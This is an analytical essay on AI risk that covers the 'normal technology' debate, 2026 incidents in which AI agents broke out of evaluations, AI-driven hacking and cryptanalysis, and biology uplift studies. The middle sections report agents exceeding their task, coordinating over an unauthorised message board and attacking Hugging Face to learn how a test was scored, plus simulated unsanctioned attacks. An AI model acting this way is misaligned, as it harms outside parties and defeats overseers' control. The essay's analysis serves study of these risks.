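Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the two groups together after they had been opponents for much of 2025. Three of them attended a two-day workshop that July to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, but found none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

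Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology and will "mostly function as a tool" until there is "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The statement defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups also say that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed, or at least stopped being useful.

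They still disagree about how likely that is. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not within a decade, and three members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone, because a system would need to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its development. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

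The statement is more cautious about safety than the word "normal" suggests. All the signatories say that alignment remains unsolved, that current systems will continue to be misaligned in ways tests often miss, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current systems autonomous control of anything critical, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they think rapidly improving AI in secret could be catastrophic.

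Both groups therefore want controls that work even if alignment fails. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will stop working as systems become increasingly superhuman, which is the same disagreement about the first arrow, moved to a later date. The signatories also agreed that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. That expectation already looks doubtful, and it was much of the reason "tool" seemed the natural word.

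### An objection to the word "normal"

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, thinks people who fear superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she also rejects the description of AI as normal. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that this description, too, presents technological change as inevitable, with science and technology always moving towards something called progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who wrote that engineers in the United States after the Second World War served the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting themselves as neutral. Watters says the public hears from both sides that it has no choice, when it does have one.

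She also asks what changed after Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), about AI that does not work as advertised. They give a partial answer in *At a glance*, where they say that the older project criticised dubious applications already in use and the newer one looks ahead. That explains the change of subject but does not address her suspicion that people have simply become used to the false claims.

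Watters concedes that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous about inevitability. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and their causal diagram leaves room for refusal, since a school that decides not to buy a chatbot cuts the diagram's first arrow. Her criticism is stronger against their assumption that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because a policy meant to help adoption gives less attention to people who would prefer to do without AI. It does not address what capable systems can do once somebody runs them.

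### Tools and agents

A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, so "tool" may be the wrong word for an AI system if it takes steps that nobody asked for.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between tool AI and agent AI. A tool AI works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent AI works out the action and then carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than most people can but leaves the driving to them. Both kinds of system may do the same calculation, so a programmer could build the tool version by leaving out the last step. Karnofsky thought that researchers who expected advanced AI to be dangerous had neglected this safer design.

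The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen answered in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would favour agents. Suppose a program can propose 200 software repairs an hour, but an engineer can review only ten. A firm that lets the program make the repairs itself gets 20 times as many. If one automatic repair in 50 causes a fault, the firm has four faults an hour to deal with, but it may well accept them in return for the extra repairs. Branwen added that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own experiments and how to use its computing time gathers more useful information than one that waits for instructions.

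Events have supported Branwen's argument. The frontier companies all sell agents, and customers let these agents write and run software for hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted much of his reasoning when they wrote that requiring human approval for every action loses out to faster methods. They therefore use "tool" differently from Karnofsky. For them, a system can act for a long time without asking anyone and still be a tool, as an aircraft's autopilot is, provided that people set its limits and can stop it. An agent is evidence against their view only if it gets past those limits.

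### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026 that happened at OpenAI. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI then said two of its most capable models were responsible and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", as reported in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

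METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. So they were still pursuing their assigned task, or at least a good score on it, when they attacked an outside company, which no person had asked them to do.

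The 700 should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because agents that run on the same model tend to respond alike to the same situation. This makes matters worse for safety, since a company cannot rely on one copy to object to what the others are doing. The messages also let each agent build on what others had found, and an operator who had estimated the risk from a single agent would have underestimated it.

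OpenAI reported that the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards and automatic reviews it uses in its products, and that a research prototype it never intended to release was mainly responsible. Scientific American reported that the known damage was limited.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly, which makes the episodes harder to interpret. A model that attacks the wrong target because of a faulty set-up may be following its instructions.

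Controlled tests are easier to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in one series of 122 runs, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8%). Before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it separately in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

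Astra, the newer model, completed attacks at more than four times Sol's rate, but this does not establish that Astra was more inclined to exceed its task. Greater skill alone could explain the whole increase. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have had to succeed in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them to produce these figures. Astra may also have tried more often. The cause makes no difference to the organisation under attack, but it matters for the remedy, because better alignment would reduce the attempts while stronger barriers would reduce the successes.

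### Two ways to read the incidents

Many security specialists thought the Hugging Face attack had a simple explanation. OpenAI ran capable hacking agents without adequate barriers, and the agents got out. On this view, the incident resembles an accident with an industrial machine whose owner had removed the guard. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* takes this position and says the event should worry security leaders, though not for the reasons OpenAI suggested. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in problems that better security can solve, but OpenAI's account of the missing safeguards supports its explanation.

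Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, however, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was entirely normal and that people in the field had worked this way for years. He said the models had since become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If he is right, nobody had removed a safeguard, but precautions that were adequate for weaker models were no longer enough, and the engineers discovered this only afterwards.

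AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning as they become more capable, making loss of control more common and more damaging. The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this, because the agents pursued their task by means that no reasonable operator would have accepted. It gives less support to the prediction about hidden reasoning, since METR could reconstruct what the agents had written to each other.

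Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between the two groups in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026). They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they write that control of AI agents "is not a solved problem". They call for research into better methods, usable products based on existing ones, and changes within the companies so that staff adopt them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

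They still emphasize the first arrow, but now expect it to take more work. In 2025 they argued that people could stay in control mainly through market forces, without technical breakthroughs or drastic policy. Research and liability law are neither breakthroughs nor drastic measures, so the two positions are consistent. But they are less confident that control will keep up by itself, and now say it depends on sufficient investment. OpenAI later paused some of its training and held back a release, so at least one company concluded that its controls had fallen behind.

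The attack also creates a difficulty for their central causal claim, that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a developer's internal test and were driven mainly by a prototype that no customer would ever have used. Running an agent with a route to the internet could reasonably be called deployment, but deployment would then start in the laboratory, before any customer, outside auditor or regulator has seen the product. The attack weakens the paperclip example too. The agents did fail an early test, as the argument predicts a badly behaved system would, but an outside company suffered the consequences.

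On the evidence so far, poor engineering explains the Hugging Face attack better than the claim that such agents are beyond control, because ordinary barriers were missing and would probably have worked. But the same evidence counts against describing AI as a tool that stays within its task unless someone misuses it, since many agents left their task without any malicious user. Operators should therefore not assume that agents will stay on task.

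None of this yet shows how agents behave under good controls. The agents at OpenAI ran without the company's usual safeguards, and AISI switched off the filters for its simulation. A more informative test would keep all known controls on and measure how often successive models get past them. If the rate stays near zero while capabilities rise, the controls are keeping greater capability from becoming greater power, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue they can. If the rate climbs with each generation, the AI Futures Project's objection will hold even for systems far short of superintelligence.

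A system that acts unasked may still fall under existing kinds of control. Employees and guard dogs also do things nobody told them to do, and courts have long held employers and owners responsible for much of the resulting damage. Such rules work well when the damage is small enough for someone to pay for it afterwards. They would be of little use after an attack on a power grid or a release of a pathogen, so the case for treating frontier agents like other hazards depends on how much harm one could do before anyone stopped it.

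## Hacking and code-breaking

The best evidence that AI gives people new powers comes from computer security. A tester can let a model attack a copy of a company's network and see whether it gets in. Nobody could safely run a comparable test with a pathogen.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake. Finding a vulnerability means searching through code, sometimes millions of lines. Turning it into an exploit means getting past the program's other protections, and many vulnerabilities never become exploits. Repairing a vulnerability means changing the code without breaking anything else, then persuading everyone who runs the program to install the new version.

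AI may not reduce the effort of finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws equally. Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws in a week. An attacker needs to exploit only one of them, but the maintainers have to repair all 100, and a hospital that installs the repairs six months late stays exposed until then. Easier searching therefore helps both sides, while easier exploitation mostly helps attackers and easier repair helps defenders.

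### Tests on a simulated network

AISI, the British institute that tested Astra, also built a simulated company network and had models attack it. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Anthropic's next model, the more capable Mythos Preview, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

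Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the later version of Mythos Preview may have been no better than the earlier one. But the tests show that a model can sometimes carry out the whole attack by itself, and an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

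That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. AISI's network had no staff defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next four much harder. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly defended networks than about well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software work, so the fast growth is probably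 not due to AISI's choice of tasks.

### Flaws in real software

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its model, so the people who maintain the software are better sources on these findings.

In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. It said it had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. An analysis of the data-transfer program curl with Mythos Preview listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no sign that the model did better than the AI tools previously used on curl. Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic for a large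 share of the world's websites, tried the model on its own code and highlighted its ability to combine several minor flaws into one working exploit.

These accounts are compatible. A browser contains far more code than curl, and other tools had already checked curl thoroughly, so the browser had more flaws left for Mythos Preview to find. Cloudflare's observation matters more for attackers than the number of flaws, because a maintainer may leave a minor flaw unrepaired for years, assuming nobody can do much with it.

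### Why more discoveries may not mean more break-ins

Sceptics have three replies. The first is that defenders already knew of more flaws than they had time to fix. If a team can fix ten flaws a week and already has 500 waiting, a tool that finds another 500 does not change how many the team fixes next week. The tool may still help the team choose which flaws to fix first, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous.

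Security researchers also had automatic methods long before large language models, such as feeding programs random inputs to see which ones cause a crash. Stenberg's experience suggests that on some software the newest model adds little to earlier tools. That argument is harder to make about AISI's network test, which required a model to connect dozens of steps and recover from its own mistakes.

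Defenders can use the same models. Unlike attackers, they have the full source code and can search it before they publish it, and each repair they make is permanent. Mozilla concluded that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. The think tank CSIS argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that AI can transform American defences, but only if governments, companies and non-profit organisations adopt it quickly and deliberately.

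Much therefore depends on how long defenders have before attackers get equally good models. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, estimated that they have months. The agencies expected the hacking abilities of the best models to become broadly available within the year, even though AI companies were withholding them or restricting access, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. They cited no secret sources, so outsiders can judge the forecast only by the public trend. A browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws in that time, but a water company whose equipment runs on software from a bankrupt supplier probably cannot repair any.

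### Attacks people have carried out

Anthropic reported the best-documented misuse in November 2025. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

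Anthropic's account supports the claim that AI lets a small team do the work of a large one. It is weaker evidence that AI gives amateurs the skills of experts, because the operators were apparently professionals, and they relied mainly on existing hacking tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate of 80% to 90% comes from the company whose product the group misused, and outside investigators have not had the records needed to confirm it.

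The incidents of late 2026 were more disruptive but are weaker evidence about AI. In October someone leaked the existence of a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, a day before a fix was available. The AI newsletter thezvi called that day probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity so far, because several unrelated incidents happened at the same time. It predicted that many small websites would never recover. The leak illustrates the difficulty of repair, since the flaw became dangerous to everyone at once when knowledge of it spread faster than the fix. But the newsletter's account does not attribute the discovery of the flaw, or any attack on it, to AI.

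In November JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard reported attacks that involved outside suppliers, and the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some of its systems offline after an incident late in the month. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that nobody has publicly linked these incidents to weaknesses in encryption, and she does not report that the attackers used AI. They may have used it without anyone noticing, since a program written with a model's help need not look different from one written without it, but for now it is a guess to count these incidents as harm done by AI.

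So the gap between tested ability and known harm is wide. Part of the reason may be that access is restricted, or that attackers see no need to change methods that still work. The gap is evidence against forecasts of serious damage within weeks of a new model's release, though it does not show that the tests were wrong.

### How encryption can fail

Repairing individual programs works only while the mathematics they all depend on remains sound. Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without a key, and it protects almost every connection between a phone, a website and a bank. Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* explains that RSA, one of the most widely used methods, works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but working backwards is hard. Multiplying 61 by 53 gives 3,233. Recovering the two primes takes longer, and when the result has hundreds of digits,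 no ordinary computer can do it in a useful time. A newer family of methods uses elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem and allow much shorter keys.

A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have prepared replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Most of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on a sheet of paper, but no known method does it efficiently in hundreds of dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

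The replacements for the old methods require more data. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that two computers must exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with a common lattice method, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic curve. To limit the amount of data, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose structured lattices for two of its main standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. A structured lattice follows a repeating pattern, so a computer can describe it with less data, but an attacker may also be able to exploit the pattern.

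In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved the known attacks on two cryptographic methods. One was a version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The other was HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. According to the security company Keyfactor, the attack effectively halved HAWK's secret key, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration. Neither result affected a system in use. In HAWK's case, AI helped defenders by exposing a weakness before anyone depended on the method.

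### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices and attributed their results to an unreleased Claude model. The journal Nature had speculated about a cryptographic breakthrough on 26 November, and three days later an Anthropic engineer posted an unexplained link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members come from institutions including MIT and Stanford. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reported that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused needless panic in boardrooms.

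The most important paper describes a quantum algorithm for problems closely related to those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time is roughly

n^(p(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and p(k) is a quantity that depends on k. The formula describes how fast the cost grows as n increases. Previously known attacks grow much faster, so for large enough n the new one must win. For small n it can be far worse. A comparison with invented costs shows how this happens.

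| Block size n | Cost of an old attack, 2^(n/2) | Cost of a new attack, n^(10 × log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^640 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^1,440 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^2,560 |

The real standards keep n fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack is faster. CIRG calculated that even 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The attack would also require a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers.

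The result still matters to cryptographers, who trust a method partly because clever people have attacked it for years without progress. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether any improvement will work against the sizes in use. Anthropic is less confident than before in the long-term security of structured lattices. But CIRG considers the other papers meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices, which are slower but have no pattern to exploit, are secure.

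It is unclear how far to trust a proof by an AI, since people have made similar claims and had to retreat. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024) reported that the researcher Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum attack on lattices in April 2024, and that other experts took eight days to find an error in his paper. In the summer of 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, claimed a fast solution to a related problem. Three other researchers then published a theorem that appears to rule out his approach, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), although Simon posted a revised version in October.

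Anthropic's claim is better supported. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* noted that Anthropic gave the results to several of CIRG's members two weeks before publication and published the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Such a check can establish that a theorem is true, but not what it means for security. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) thinks many of the headlines missed this distinction.

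### The discoveries nobody has named

In their joint statement of 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices found no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption, but they also revealed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The lattice results do not obviously fit this description, because they concern the newer methods that are only now replacing RSA and elliptic curves. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Crimes.bg's *Уолстрийт Джърнъл": САЩ предупредиха за нови заплахи от изкуствения интелект*, a US official later confirmed that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery but refused to name the companies.

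The NSA also advised the operators of classified and military networks separately, describing the discoveries as part of a "significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement within the government. Steve Povolny, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, gave ITPro a better reading, which is that the two documents address different questions. Nobody can read well-encrypted messages today, but spies are already storing them to read later. If a hospital sends a child's genetic test results this year, they will still be sensitive in 2070, and stronger encryption in 2031 will not protect a copy made in 2026.

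The NSA's advice offers a few clues about what the companies found. The agency told operators to remove several methods that it had never approved for these networks, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not claim anyone had broken or weakened them. The NSA also suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. That would be odd advice if the NSA knew of a fast way to break RSA at every key length, but sensible if the discovery only made shorter keys somewhat weaker. The evidence for this inference is thin, since the NSA may have just repeated older guidance.

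Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that companies had been briefed on something that was "a big deal". When asked which systems it affected, he said to assume anything with RSA or elliptic curves. He later added that "we're not doomed" and that there was time before anybody released a technique, according to TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'*. Cloudflare and seven other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, jointly backed the government's advice.

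Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, had fallen by more than 15% to $51,000 by the next morning, according to The Block's *'No need to panic'* (2026). Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a lot of bitcoin, replied that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack. He has an obvious interest in calming the market, but the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi reached much the same view. Kobeissi told people to take the warnings seriously but to treat a break of the common 256-bit curves as a hypothesis without evidence, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*.

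The most important claim in this field is the hardest to assess because the details are secret. Publishing them might help attackers, so the secrecy does not suggest a bluff, but it does not confirm a breakthrough either. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that AI has found something about encryption in use that the NSA considers worth acting on, but that does not yet let anyone break the encryption widely.

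### The move to post-quantum encryption

Both the lattice papers and the unnamed discoveries led to advice to replace RSA and elliptic curves sooner. Although Anthropic had just reduced confidence in the replacements, CIRG argues that waiting would leave people with the weaker protection, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new attack would need. It recommends the highest security level each application can support. It also favours hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them, and wants NIST to standardise more alternatives even if they are slower.

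President Trump ordered a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography in June 2026. Under the resulting federal memo, agencies must protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and should switch the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain wants its highest-priority work finished by 1 January 2031.

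Progress in adopting post-quantum encryption is uneven. In 2025, it protected more than 35% of the web traffic from human users that passed through Cloudflare, because a few large companies could switch it on for everyone. Organisations that have to change their own equipment are much slower, and ITPro cites a report in which only 27% of companies were due to be ready in good time. The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* reports that when a speaker at a specialist conference in Amsterdam on 3 December asked who had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic curves, nobody raised a hand. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimated there that the transition would cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years.

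That is a modest price for protection against a general failure of encryption, and the remedy existed before AI made it urgent, so the episode supports the case for resilience. But the remedy will take until 2035 on the government's schedule, while AISI measures the progress of models in months, which is a weakness in that case. Part of the problem also calls for containment, because if an AI company discovers a working attack, anyone who steals it gains the same ability. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that the companies should secure their models like national security assets.

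### How new are these abilities?

The best-supported claim is that AI lets a few people work at a scale that used to require many. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by one model in a single release, and a small group of spies targeted about 30 organisations while AI did most of the work. A large intelligence agency could already find flaws and spy on this scale, so the power is new only to smaller groups.

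AI plausibly gives ordinary people the skills of expert hackers, but this is much less certain. In AISI's test, the model supplied the expertise for all 32 steps, which suggests that a user would need little of their own. But specialists set up the test, and the network had no active defences. A more direct test would have novices attack a defended network, and compare those who have a frontier model with those who have only the usual tools. No such test has been published, so warnings about amateurs with the powers of a state are still forecasts.

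In ordinary hacking, there is little sign that AI can do what no human expert could, and Mozilla's remark about elite researchers counts against the idea. Cryptography is a better candidate, since two well-known attempts at comparable results on lattices had run into trouble before Anthropic's model produced one. That algorithm gives nobody any power, because it needs a machine that does not exist and would be too slow even if it did. But if one of the unnamed discoveries leads to a practical attack on elliptic curves with ordinary computers, whoever holds it will be able to read and forge messages protected by cryptography that no government is publicly known to have broken.

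## Biological weapons

Biology is the field where people most often predict that AI will give individuals a superpower. A contagious pathogen multiplies after its release, so the damage does not depend on how much an attacker can make or carry. Few people know how to produce one, and in the earlier calculation of willing and able actors, the danger grows in proportion to the share who are able. In biology, unlike in hacking, researchers have compared novices with and without frontier models on harmless tasks.

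People who warn about AI and biology claim either that AI lets novices do what trained people can already do, or that it lets experts do what no one could do before, such as design a weapon that existing vaccines and treatments do not stop. The second claim concerns far fewer people, most of whom already have laboratories and colleagues. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because teaching a beginner patiently and accurately takes different abilities from giving an expert new ideas.

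### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and divide them at random into two groups. The control group uses ordinary tools such as search engines and videos, while the test group also has AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and assessors judge the results without knowing who had AI. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Without a control group, a 60% success rate could mean that the AI helped or that the task was easy.

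Researchers cannot let volunteers build a biological weapon, so they test related abilities through written questions, planning or analysis tasks on a computer, or harmless laboratory procedures. These methods can give different results for the same model. An expert who writes a test question has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong and describe it. Researchers also often test a model without a user, who may misunderstand a correct answer or trust a false one. Finally, laboratory work consists of many steps that all have to succeed. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time scores 90% on a test of the separate steps, but completes the whole procedure only 35% of the time.

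### Tests at a computer

Models overtook specialists on written tests some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). On a virology test that includes images, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and experts averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026). Mythos 5, the previous model, scored 0.59, so this test no longer separates the newest models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with many biology tests, but also recent gains on the hardest tasks, which are supposed to be the most relevant to real danger.

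These scores are for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who used the models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. But they generally did worse than the models did alone, so they did not make full use of the models' capability.

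Two early Anthropic studies, described in Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), had different results. In 2024, Anthropic had people carry out basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped. Later, it gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who had only the internet. The second study used a newer model and an easier task, so either could explain the difference.

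### Tacit knowledge

The main reason to doubt that good answers from an AI model make people dangerous is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A baker can write down the oven temperature, but an apprentice has to handle a lot of dough to learn when it has been kneaded enough. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds: judgment that experts could put into words but usually have not, physical skill, and knowledge spread across a team. A language model may be able to supply much of the first kind, because it was trained on many scattered remarks by experts. It is harder to see how written answers could supply physical skill.

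Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think the barrier is weaker than many people assume. They estimate that a novice can learn simple manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse do not require that skill. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but those students had teachers, colleagues and several years. An uplift study has to test whether AI can replace the teachers.

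### The laboratory trial

The largest published test of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), conducted in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

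The trial had five tasks. Three formed a core series: growing cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. Together they model, with a harmless virus, how someone would produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
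| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Later estimate for the core sequence | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Later estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse, but two more successes would have put it ahead. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The sequence was so difficult that few people completed it, which left the trial too small to measure AI's effect reliably. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

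They therefore also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, which produced the two later estimates. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20% of novices can manage a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% can with AI, but anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data.

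The interval ranges from AI slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their success. It makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement very unlikely, at least for models and users like those in the trial. It is therefore hard to defend a warning that mid-2025 chatbots had given beginners the skills of virologists.

A modest gain per task could still compound over a long project. If AI made each of ten necessary steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become about 29 times as likely to succeed. The trial shows little sign of such compounding, since the estimated gain for the three core tasks together is no higher than for a single task. But this result covers only three tasks, and the uncertainty is large.

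AI seemed to help people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% completed that task with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But this was only one of several comparisons, and it excluded everyone who dropped out.

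The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies whose models were tested, partly funded the study. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers committed to a main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from, so it would have been hard to influence the result.

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the tasks into one project, all of which made their work easier than a real attacker's would be. But they also had little working time and only four hours of training in how to use AI, which made it harder. The results are therefore not a reliable measure of the worst that AI could do.

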